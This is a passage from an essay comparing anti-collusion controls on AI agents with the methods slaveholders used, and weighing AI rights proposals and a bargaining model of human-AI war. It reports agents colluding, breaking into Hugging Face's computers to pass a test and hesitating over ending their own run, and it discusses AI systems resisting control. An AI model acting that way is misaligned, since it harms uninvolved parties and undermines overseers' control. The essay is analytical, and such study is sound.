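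The remaining difference is punishment. Slaveholders ruled by terror, which depended on people's fear of pain, death and separation from their families. Nobody knows whether shutdown matters to a model in any comparable way. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its own run for an experiment because it would lose its chance of passing, but agreed after deciding that this chance was probably close to zero. Agents that believed they had already failed were more willing to take risks for the group, so a penalty that leaves an agent with no chance of success could encourage collusion.

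Penalties in training, by contrast, change the model's weights, which makes some behaviour less likely whether or not the model fears anything. Lowering a model's score to discourage collusion is closer to changing its preferences than to threatening it.

### The moral difference

Enslaved people were human beings held by force and treated as property. Slaveholders took their labour, punished them for praying or learning to read, and sold their children. Enslaved people owed slaveholders no obedience and had every right to resist. Whenever a patrol or an informer stopped a revolt, slavery went on. By contrast, a developer who stops agents from breaking into another company's computers is protecting people who have done nothing wrong.

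People disagree about whether an AI model can be wronged. Some philosophers think that a computer running the right processes could have feelings that matter morally, while others think that only living things can. What a model says can't settle the question, because a model trained on human writing might use the language of feelings whether or not it felt anything. For example, when other agents pressed one of the July agents to risk its task, it made what it called an "emotional check" before agreeing.

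Slaveholders could not honestly claim such uncertainty. They talked with the people they enslaved every day, and they wrote laws on the assumption that these people could plan, make promises and testify in court. The Negro Act of 1740 treated enslaved people as property but also set the death penalty for those who conspired to rebel. Slaveholders denied enslaved people's rights because they profited from doing so. AI companies also have a financial reason to deny that their models have interests. That is a good reason for outsiders to study the question, though the denial could still be true.

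#### Critics of the comparison

Some critics object to comparing AI with slavery at all. In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argue that robots are not the kind of thing that can have rights. They point out that slavery dehumanizes people, which cannot happen to a machine because it was never human. They also think debates about robot rights draw attention away from people technology already harms, such as badly paid workers and those treated unfairly by biased systems.

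The comparison also risks making enslaved people look like a security problem, which is how slaveholders, who wrote most of the surviving records, saw them. One answer is that we can compare methods of control without comparing the people or machines subject to them. For example, studying how messages got past a patrol does not imply that the people carrying them resembled software.

If only the methods matter, however, slavery may not be the best source of lessons. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* draws on the tools that governments use against collusion between people, such as companies that secretly fix prices. Stopping these companies is not unjust, and a company that wants more profit resembles an agent that wants a higher score more closely than an enslaved person does. But competition officials rarely try to control where people travel, whom they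 meet and what they read, so the history of slavery provides evidence about broad limits on communication that the history of price-fixing cannot.

#### Bryson's view of robots as tools

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson opposes rights for AI. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that people own robots completely and decide their goals, so we should not treat robots as persons or hold them responsible for what they do. By "slave" she means a servant that someone owns, and she is not defending human slavery. She worries that treating machines like people leads us to care less about actual people and to misplace responsibility. On her view, OpenAI's agents could not be guilty of the attack on Hugging Face, and any blame would belong to humans.

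The incident makes one part of her argument harder to accept, because OpenAI did not choose the goals its agents pursued on the message board and learned of them only later. Bryson could reply that a tool that behaves unexpectedly is still a tool, and that her view includes goals people set indirectly, through training. That is a good reply about responsibility, but it does not settle whether a model could be wronged. If a company accidentally built something that could suffer, the suffering would matter even though the company meant to build a tool. Bryson says we should avoid building such machines, but we can do that only if we can recognize them.

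### Legal rights as an alternative to restriction

Some philosophers and legal scholars propose giving AI systems rights so that they have less reason to resist. This argument does not require AI to have feelings. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers future systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours and the ability to plan strategically. He thinks people may well enslave such systems, and that enslavement would give the systems "a powerful incentive" to start a civil war. He suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), he and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm.

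#### Why a bargain might fail

Goldstein relies on a standard model of war as failed bargaining. Suppose humans and AI systems are competing for resources worth 100. The AI systems would have a 30% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 20 to the AI systems (30 − 10) and 60 to humans (70 − 10), so both sides would do better with any deal that gives the AI systems between 20 and 40.

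The deal can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI systems put their chance of winning at 60%, they will demand at least 50, while humans will offer no more than 40. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

A deal can also fail because one side is gaining power. If the AI systems' chance of winning will rise to 70% next year, they could then demand at least 60, leaving humans at most 40. Humans could expect 60 by fighting now, so they might refuse to wait. Goldstein therefore also recommends limiting increases in AI capabilities. Rights alone would not solve this problem, because humans would have to trust the AI systems to keep the deal once they were stronger.

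#### Would rights make AI systems safer?

Critics object that an AI system with rights would still break the law whenever it expected to gain and not be caught. A system that wanted to earn money could trade honestly and also commit fraud. Property could even give it more resources for harming people. Supporters reply that humans have conflicting goals too, yet most find it more profitable to trade than to steal. They add that rights would give an AI system something to lose, which could make punishment meaningful. This reply is reasonable for a system that cares about its future property and cannot easily escape the law, but it fails for one powerful enough to take what it wants.

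Goldstein's proposal faces a further difficulty because AI models can be copied. If each copy had a vote, a company could create a million voters in an afternoon. If all the copies shared one vote or one bank account, lawmakers would have to decide which copy could use it, and whether punishing one copy for a crime would be fair to the others. A country would have to answer these questions before adopting the proposal.

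Jamaica's treaties with the Maroons, which guaranteed their freedom in return for help against revolts, are a historical example of such a bargain. The Maroons honored the treaties in 1760 by fighting against Tacky's rebels. Legal freedom therefore gave a dangerous opponent a reason to cooperate, but at the expense of people who were still enslaved. The peace did not last everywhere, and after a new war in 1795–96 the colony deported more than five hundred Maroons to Nova Scotia, although a British general had promised that they could stay on the island. Once they had surrendered, they had no way to enforce his promise.

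The Maroons were owed their freedom whether or not it made the colony safer. Unless AI systems turn out to have moral claims of their own, the case for giving them rights depends entirely on whether rights would reduce conflict. Rights would also have done little to prevent the collusion seen so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the right to own property would not have helped them do that.
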